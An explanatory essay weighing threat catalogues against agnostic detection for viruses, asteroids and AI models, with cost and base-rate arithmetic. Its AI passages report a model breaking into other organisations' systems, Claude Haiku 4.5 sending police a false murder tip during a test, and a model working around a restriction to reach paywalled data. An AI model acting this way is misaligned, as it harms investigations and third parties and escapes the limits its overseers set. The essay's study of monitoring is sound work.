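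Aircraft may be a better place to look than city sewers. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, describes a comparison by SecureBio with Ginkgo Biosecurity and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The team sampled wastewater at Boston's airport, where a single device receives toilet waste from many flights, and at a treatment plant that serves the city. Human viruses' share of sequencing reads was typically 13 times larger in the aircraft samples, mainly because those samples contained fewer sewer bacteria. The share was larger for all ten groups of viruses the team examined, so it would probably be larger for an unknown virus too.

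McLaren estimates that when 1 in 1,000 people have SARS-CoV-2, detecting it takes about $1,000 of sequencing for a city wastewater sample and $75 for a sample from aircraft. The other rows of the table are based on the assumption that the cost rises in proportion as infections become rarer, and the last column on the assumption that infections double every three days.

| People infected | Sequencing cost, city | Sequencing cost, aircraft | Extra warning compared with 1 in 100 |
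|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 | $7.50 | None |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $75 | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | $750 | 20 days |

Each additional ten days of warning requires ten times as much sequencing, so the price of sequencing matters a great deal. By 2025 it had fallen below $1,000 per billion read pairs, about an eighth of what the observatory had estimated two years earlier. But sequencing is only part of the expense. Psomopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that wastewater samples vary in complexity and that laboratories need skilled staff to handle them.

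The aircraft figure in the bottom row is also optimistic, because an airport sample contains waste from far fewer people than a city's does. If 2,000 people contributed to it and 1 in 10,000 travellers were infected, the chance that it included waste from an infected person would be only 18%. More sequencing can't find a virus that isn't in the sample, so the programme would have to collect samples on more days or at more airports.

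The team analysed samples from only one airport and four days in December 2023. McLaren says the team still has to find out whether viruses usually appear in aircraft wastewater before they cause outbreaks nearby.

#### How long detection takes

Delay can cancel out the benefit of a sensitive test. If shipping, sequencing and analysis take ten days, an outbreak that doubles every three days grows tenfold before anybody sees the result. A laboratory that did a tenth of the sequencing but reported immediately would detect the outbreak at about the same time.

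The Boston samples came from the CDC's Traveler-based Genomic Surveillance programme, which also collects nasal swabs from volunteers arriving at US airports. In the winter of 2021–22 it reported the BA.2 variant of SARS-CoV-2 a week earlier than anyone else in the country, and the BA.3 variant 43 days earlier. These results show that testing travellers can give early warning, but the programme was looking for variants of a known virus.

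British health agencies have concentrated on hospital patients. St Thomas' Hospital in London sequences samples from people with severe respiratory infections and can return a result within about six hours. In December 2024 the government announced plans to extend the service to up to 30 hospital sites. A hospital can't detect an outbreak this way until somebody is seriously ill, and a good wastewater programme might detect it sooner. But a sample from a patient's lungs usually contains far more of the virus than sewage does, and the doctor can use the result to choose a treatment.

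Wille and colleagues suggest that monitoring the places where people and animals meet may be more productive than trying to rank viruses by risk. Such monitoring could detect a farm worker's infection long before the virus reached a city's sewage or an aircraft.

#### Using both kinds of test

PCR is cheaper and more sensitive than sequencing for any one virus, but each additional virus requires paying for another test. If a PCR test cost $25, for example, testing for 40 known viruses would cost $1,000 and would not detect unknown ones. Sequencing detects every virus that is plentiful enough in the sample, at no extra cost per virus.

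Russell and colleagues suggest using occasional untargeted sequencing to decide what routine, cheaper tests should look for. Moving from sequencing to a targeted test can be quick. Scientists identified SARS-CoV-2 by sequencing patient samples without a target, and had a complete genome within days. In January 2020, a PCR test was available days after the genome became public, so other laboratories could search for the virus at the price of a PCR test.

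Both methods depend on taking the right kind of sample. When H5N1 bird flu spread among American dairy cattle in 2024, only 10% of nasal swabs and blood samples tested positive. Investigators then tested milk because the cows had inflamed udders, and 80% of those samples were positive. Doctors and vets who report strange symptoms are therefore an important part of any system for detecting unknown diseases.

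### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 samples contains something anomalous, and that a test flags 95% of these samples and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. The table shows the expected results for a million samples.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly anomalous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

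Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.9%, are real. A programme that tests 100 samples a day will have a false alarm almost every day and a real alarm about every 15 weeks. By the time a real alarm comes, the staff may have stopped taking alarms seriously.

If b is the share of samples that are truly anomalous, s the test's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f(1-b)}.$$

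Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly help, because the share of alarms that are real would still be only 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise that share to 49%.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson imagined a network that produced a million log records a day and suffered two attacks, each of which left traces in ten records. Even if a detector caught every trace, about a third of its alarms would be false if it wrongly flagged just one ordinary record in 100,000. Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited more by its false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. Signature detectors have the same problem, but it is worse for anomaly detectors because people do harmless new things all the time.

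The usual remedy is to follow a cheap test with a more careful one. If a laboratory gave the 10,094 flagged samples another test of the same accuracy, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be real. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. Contamination, for example, would probably cause errors in both, so the laboratory would need a fresh sample.

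Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search in stages for cases in which the company's AI models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had found three cases in about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did) and a fourth in a set that this search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A quick check flagged 9.2 million, which Anthropic's model Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

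That is one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. At a minute each, a person working full time would have needed about 85 years to read them all. AI reviewers make searches this large practical, but the results depend on how often the reviewers miss something.

### What a list of harmless things is good for

Many false alarms have the same few causes. One of the viruses in the Boston samples was pepper mild mottle virus, which infects pepper plants and reaches the sewage through people who eat peppers. If virologists had never described it, a sequencing programme would find an unidentified virus in human waste wherever it sampled. Because the virus is in the databases, software can ignore it.

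In the earlier example with a million samples, suppose a catalogue of harmless things could explain some of the 9,999 false alarms without hiding any of the 95 real ones.

| False alarms the catalogue explains | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 100 | 49% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 90% |

Detection improves most when the last few common harmless things are added to the list. Virus catalogues are therefore useful even without forecasting. The many harmless viruses in them make it harder to predict the next pandemic, but they help software recognise what is normal.

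Astronomers use their catalogue of known asteroids every night to identify new ones. Without it, they could not have distinguished the 11,000 asteroids that the Rubin Observatory discovered in its trial observations from the 80,000 known ones it also observed.

Gaps in the list of harmless objects can lead to embarrassing mistakes. In January 2025 the Minor Planet Center announced a new near-Earth asteroid called 2018 CN41, then withdrew it within a day. The object was the Tesla car that SpaceX had launched towards the orbit of Mars in 2018.

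A wrong entry in a list is more serious than a missing one. A security team that has marked a program as harmless may ignore warnings about it after an attacker has taken it over. The people who maintain the list therefore need to recheck old entries as well as add new ones.

### Asteroids found hours before impact

The Asteroid Terrestrial-impact Last Alert System (ATLAS), the survey that discovered 2024 YR4, photographs most of the night sky every day or so with small telescopes in both hemispheres. Its designers expected it to give about a day's warning of an asteroid that would explode with the energy of 30,000 tonnes of TNT, a week for five million tonnes, and three weeks for 100 million.

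When a survey reports a moving object that isn't in the catalogue, the Minor Planet Center posts the measurements online, and a JPL program called Scout analyses them within minutes. The measurements cover too short a time to determine the object's distance, so Scout tries many combinations of distance and speed towards or away from the Earth. It calculates an orbit for each combination, gives more weight to orbits that fit the measurements well, and estimates the chance of an impact by adding up the weights of the orbits that end in one.

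On 19 November 2022, seven minutes after the first measurements of an object about a metre across went online, Scout calculated a 25% chance that it would hit the Earth. At that point, the possible impact area stretched from Mexico to the Atlantic. Other observers, including amateurs in Kansas, quickly measured its position again, and the forecast narrowed to southern Ontario. The asteroid, now called 2022 WJ1, burned up there less than four hours after its discovery.

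The process can also fail at the last step. In October 2024 an ATLAS telescope photographed the small asteroid 2024 UQ about two hours before it hit the atmosphere. The asteroid was near the edge of the images, and the software did not identify it as a moving object until later. By the time the measurements reached Scout and similar systems, it had already burned up over the Pacific.

Between 2008 and 2024, astronomers detected 11 asteroids before impact, at most about 21 hours ahead. The first, 2008 TC3, was about four metres across, and scientists later collected pieces of it from the desert in Sudan. Even a few hours' notice would have been useful at Chelyabinsk.

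Scout can tolerate false alarms because they are quick and easy to check. Another observer points a telescope at the object, and an hour later the impact has usually become either much more likely or impossible. Checking an unfamiliar sequence in sewage may take days and require new samples, so a virus programme has to be much more careful about when it raises the alarm.

### A false tip to the police

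Companies that test AI models also need to notice behaviour that nobody thought to list. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

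Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but this list did not rule out sending forms. Like a catalogue of signatures, the list covered the kinds of trouble people had thought of.

The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the homicide investigators. That protected the investigation but didn't alert anyone to the cause. The police had the tip and Anthropic had the record of what its model had done, but neither knew the tip and the record were connected.

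| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovered it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic told the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic published its report | 83 |

The police called the delay of two months or more "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases, such as a model working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. The company judged that all had minimal real-world impact. It left out the names of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave fewer details than it otherwise would have. This precaution is reasonable, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check the company's judgement of the impact or to search their own records for similar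 cases.

An alarm when the model submitted the form would not have prevented the tip, although Anthropic could have apologised the next day and stopped the test. Detecting an outbreak early can prevent most of the harm because the outbreak grows after the first infection, but any harm from a single false tip happens as soon as somebody acts on it. For actions like this, agnostic detection mainly gives warning of the next case, and only if somebody reads the alarm and changes the test.

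Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It could also have software hold any form addressed to a police force or government agency until a person approves it. This would require a short list of sensitive recipients instead of a long list of forbidden actions. Incident-reporting laws would not have shortened the 72 days it took to discover the tip, because their deadlines start only when a company knows what happened.

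## Weighing what a catalogue costs against the warning it buys

Money that a government spends on a longer list can't go towards detecting the threats the list misses. To divide a budget sensibly, officials need to know what each approach costs and how much harm it is likely to prevent. Astronomers can estimate both for asteroids, though the estimates depend heavily on a few assumptions. For viruses and AI models, only the costs are reasonably clear.

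### What the programmes cost

In July 2026 GAO put the full cost of the NEO Surveyor space telescope at $1.595 billion, including $1.229 billion for development. The project has little money in reserve, and NASA has committed only to a launch by June 2028, nine months after its target date. Engineers recently found that they may need three observations of an asteroid instead of two to track its orbit well enough. Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* puts the budget of NASA's whole planetary defence office at about $150 million a year in 2022.

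Cataloguing viruses would cost about as much as a space telescope. Anthony and colleagues estimated that mammals carry 320,000 viruses, and that finding all of them would cost $6.3 billion, while finding 85% would cost $1.4 billion. The first 85% would cost about $5,000 per virus and the rest about $100,000 each, because finding rare viruses takes far more samples. The Global Virome Project's $1.2 billion would likewise pay for finding most, but not all, of the viruses it was looking for.

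Monitoring can be much cheaper. Sequencing one aircraft wastewater sample a day at each of 20 airports would cost $5.5 million a year, based on the $750 a sample calculated earlier for detecting a virus that infects 1 in 10,000 people. Collecting the samples and paying the staff would add to that.

An AI registry mainly needs officials. If it employed 50 people at a full cost of $250,000 each, it would cost $12.5 million a year. (This is an illustration, not a published estimate.)

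### NASA's 2003 study

The team that chose the 140-metre threshold also calculated whether the search would be worth the money. NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) sorts asteroids by size and repeats the calculation for each group.

1. **Impact rate.** The team estimated that about 8,400 asteroids between 141 and 177 metres across had orbits that pass close to the Earth's. Together they would hit about once in 14,000 years.
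2. **Expected damage.** The blast from one of these would destroy everything within about 40 km. If people were spread evenly over the globe, it would kill 58,000 of them, which averages out at about four deaths a year.
3. **Remaining danger.** Existing surveys would have found only about 2% of this group by 2008, so nearly all of that danger would remain. Adding up all the sizes, and including tsunamis and effects on the climate, gave 293 casualties a year. The plausible range was 81 to 1,105.
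4. **Share resolved.** The team simulated each proposed telescope to find the completeness C it would reach and the chance W that it would spot an unlisted asteroid on its final approach.

A listed impactor could be deflected, which would save both people and buildings. A late warning would save only people, through evacuation. If hₚ is the yearly expected loss of life in dollars and hᵢ the yearly expected loss of property, then

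$$\text{yearly benefit} = C\,(h_P + h_I) + W\,(1-C)\,h_P.$$

The team valued a life at $1.6 million, a worldwide average, and added $98,000 per person for property. Systems that could reach the 90% goal within 20 years cost $236 million to $397 million. Under the central damage estimate, every system paid for itself in its first year.

The result looked better than it otherwise would partly because tsunamis accounted for 53% of the remaining danger. The team expected most of the people affected by tsunamis to escape, and used the number affected as a measure of property damage. In the 2017 update, Stokes and colleagues put the tsunami share at only about 1%.

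The team also adjusted future benefits for inflation but did not discount them further, although economists usually give less weight to distant benefits. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a century of steady benefits is worth about 32 times one year's benefit, instead of 100.

The 2017 update still favoured the search. It valued the remaining danger at $757 million a year and estimated that suitable systems would cost $750 million to $2 billion. If completing the catalogue to 90% cut dollar losses by the same proportion as casualties, a little over half, the search would save about $420 million a year. Even the most expensive system would then pay for itself in about five years.

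### What doubling completeness would buy

Recent studies collected by Nugent and colleagues mostly put the rate of impacts by objects over 140 metres at 4 to 9 in 100,000 a year. That is a 0.4% to 0.9% chance of an impact in the next century. Raising completeness from 45% to 90% would add another 45% of the population to the list, so the chance that the extra searching reveals an impact due in that century is

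$$0.45 \times (0.4\%\ \text{to}\ 0.9\%) \approx 0.2\%\ \text{to}\ 0.4\%.$$

The search can be worth paying for even though it has a more than 99% chance of finding nothing on course to hit us, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for a house that never burns down.

Suppose the improvement costs $1.6 billion, about the price of NEO Surveyor. The impact rate is 6 in 100,000 a year, and the first 20 years don't count because astronomers need time to find the asteroid and engineers need time to deflect it. Deflection works 80% of the time. NASA's 2003 blast figures imply an average of about 120,000 deaths per impact for asteroids between 140 and 900 metres. The expected number of lives saved is then

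$$0.00006 \times 80 \times 0.45 \times 0.8 \times 120{,}000 \approx 207.$$

At $10 million per life, the benefit is $2.1 billion, or 1.3 times the cost. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Central value | Alternatives | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impacts a year | 6 in 100,000 | 4 to 9 in 100,000 | 0.9 to 1.9 |
| Deaths per impact | 120,000 | 30,000 to 500,000 | 0.3 to 5.4 |
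| Value of a life | $10 million | $3 million to $14 million | 0.4 to 1.8 |
| Chance that deflection works | 80% | 20% to 100% | 0.3 to 1.6 |
| Discount rate | 0 | 3% a year | 0.3 |

The impact rate, which astronomers have studied most, matters least here. The average number of deaths is much less certain because it depends on where the asteroid lands. In the 2003 simulations, about 70% of impacts by asteroids around 157 metres across killed ten people or fewer, while 2% killed more than a million.

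*Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection Technologies to Prevent Catastrophic Impacts on Earth*, a newer analysis by Palley, Jose and colleagues, reaches conclusions that also depend on the value of a life. According to a summary from one of their universities, Darden School of Business' *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection*, the Rubin Observatory is worth its cost if a life is worth more than $1.18 million, and adding NEO Surveyor is worthwhile above $3 million. But the researchers assumed that NEO Surveyor would cost $800 million, about half of GAO's figure. Doubling the cost would raise the $3 million threshold to roughly $6 million. That is well below the $14.2 million that the US road safety agency uses, but about twice NASA's worldwide average from 2003, adjusted for inflation.

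#### The few large asteroids still missing

The example leaves out impacts large enough to disrupt the climate, and including them could change the answer more than anything in the table. Stokes and colleagues' estimates imply that a 90% complete catalogue would reduce expected casualties by more than 100 a year, with only about ten of those from smaller impacts. In the example, the reduction is about three deaths a year before allowing for failed deflections. If Stokes and colleagues are right, the search is well worth its cost, mainly because it would find most of the large asteroids that astronomers have missed.

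Palley and colleagues find instead that asteroids of 500 metres or more now pose a smaller total threat than those of 140 metres or less, because astronomers have already found nearly all the large ones. The disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about how many large asteroids remain undiscovered and how big one has to be to affect the whole world.

The largest asteroids are the hardest to deflect. Mainzer and colleagues write that hitting an asteroid with a spacecraft typically deflects it only if it is less than a kilometre across and there are about 5 to 50 years of warning. Stokes and colleagues' figures measure how much of the danger a survey would identify, not how much people could prevent. Early warning of a two-kilometre asteroid would let governments store food, but they might still be unable to stop the impact.

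### Why each improvement buys less

A budget can have a high average return even when the last part of it achieves little. The table below uses the costs and returns from the 2003 study, with the central estimate of damage.

| Telescope | Cost | Benefit after 10 years | Benefit after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINEAR, an existing survey | $12.5 million | $2.3 billion | $11 billion |
| New one-metre telescope in Hawaii | $34.7 million | $4.1 billion | $32 billion |
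| One-metre telescope in an orbit like Venus's | $328 million | $4.4 billion | $46 billion |

The space telescope produced benefits worth 13 times its cost in ten years. But it cost $293 million more than the telescope in Hawaii and produced only about $230 million more in benefits over that decade. The extra spending paid off only over a longer period.

A catalogue's returns fall over time, partly because the easiest objects are found first. NEO Surveyor should find two-thirds of the large hazardous asteroids in five years, or about 13% a year. Getting to 90% would take another five to seven years, at 3% to 5% a year. Continuing would still be cheaper than starting again, since NASA would already have paid for the telescope.

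The objects not yet catalogued are also smaller on average. By NASA's 2003 figures, the blast from a one-kilometre asteroid would kill about 29 times as many people as that from a 157-metre one. If both are equally likely to hit, finding the larger one removes about 29 times as much danger.

### Why the sum doesn't yet work for viruses and AI models

Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid Detection* (2013) calls asteroid risk "extremely quantifiable", unlike other possible global catastrophes such as nuclear war. Pandemics are also fairly easy to quantify up to a point, since historians can count them and economists can estimate the damage. The missing figure is the chance that listing a virus leads somebody to prevent an outbreak.

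Orbital mechanics and the DART test give a rough idea of that chance for an asteroid, but there is no example to start from for a virus that has never infected people. A break-even calculation gives the smallest chance that would justify the cost, but it can't show whether the real chance is that high.

The price of a virus list also excludes the cost of acting on it. Carroll and colleagues thought that the first phases of the Global Virome Project were unlikely to produce vaccines or other countermeasures. If the project found 800,000 viruses, taking vaccines against the most worrying 0.1% through early trials, at $50 million each, would cost $40 billion, more than 30 times the price of the list. Asteroids don't pose this problem because engineers have to deflect only the one that is forecast to hit.

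For AI models, even the rate and size of future disasters are unknown. The $12.5 million registry would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by 1 in 800. That reduction is small, so a registry may be a reasonable bet, but no record of past disasters shows whether the registry would achieve it.

### Dividing money between listing and detection

A budget holder can still compare the two approaches by asking what the next $100 million would add to each. The chance of early warning is again completeness (c) times the share of listed threats that people can forecast early enough (f). Early warning prevents a share E of the harm, and late warning a smaller share L. If the list gives no early warning, agnostic detection has a chance d of giving a late one. The share of harm prevented is then

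$$c f E + (1 - c f)\,d L.$$

Raising c by a small amount Δc adds Δc × f × (E − dL). We subtract dL because detection might have given a late warning anyway. Raising d by Δd adds Δd × (1 − cf) × L.

The examples below assume that d is 30% and that $100 million would raise it by five percentage points. The list starts 45% complete for large asteroids, 2% complete for viruses and practically empty for small asteroids. Most of the inputs are guesses, and anyone using the method should replace them.

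| | Asteroids over 140 m | Asteroids around 20 m | Animal viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the list (Δc) | 3 points | 0.1 points | 4 points |
| Early forecast possible (f) | 95% | 95% | 1% |
| Harm early warning prevents (E) | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| Harm late warning prevents (L) | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| **Extra harm prevented by listing** | **2.0%** | **0.06%** | **0.02%** |
| **Extra harm prevented by detection** | **0.9%** | **4.0%** | **1.5%** |

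Listing is the better choice for large asteroids because early warning allows deflection. Small asteroids are too numerous to list, and a late warning of one is nearly as useful as an early one. Listing is not worthwhile for viruses because forecasts are so poor. With the other inputs unchanged, f would have to exceed 90% before listing viruses became the better choice. The expected harm from accidents and misuse would also have to be subtracted from the benefit.

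The best division of funding between cataloguing and late warning changes as the catalogue grows. In one low-damage case from the 2003 study, a new telescope's late warnings were worth $81 million in its first year, while its additions to the catalogue were worth $17 million. The additions overtook the warnings in the sixth year, and by the tenth they were worth $70 million and the warnings $44 million. A funder who looked only at the first year would have undervalued the catalogue, which remains useful after the search ends.

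The same telescope can both catalogue asteroids and give late warning of an impact, but its location affects which it does better. The 2003 team found that telescopes in orbits like Venus's were best for cataloguing, while those nearer the Earth were better at spotting asteroids on their final approach. A second telescope in the southern hemisphere improved late warning more than it improved the catalogue.

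For viruses, the most useful early spending may be on measuring f. Researchers could freeze a ranked list today and publish a sealed record of its predictions. After each new outbreak, they would check whether the virus was on the list, how high it ranked and whether anyone had acted on the entry. New human viruses emerge only a few times a decade, so results would come slowly, but keeping the record would cost very little compared with a billion-dollar search.
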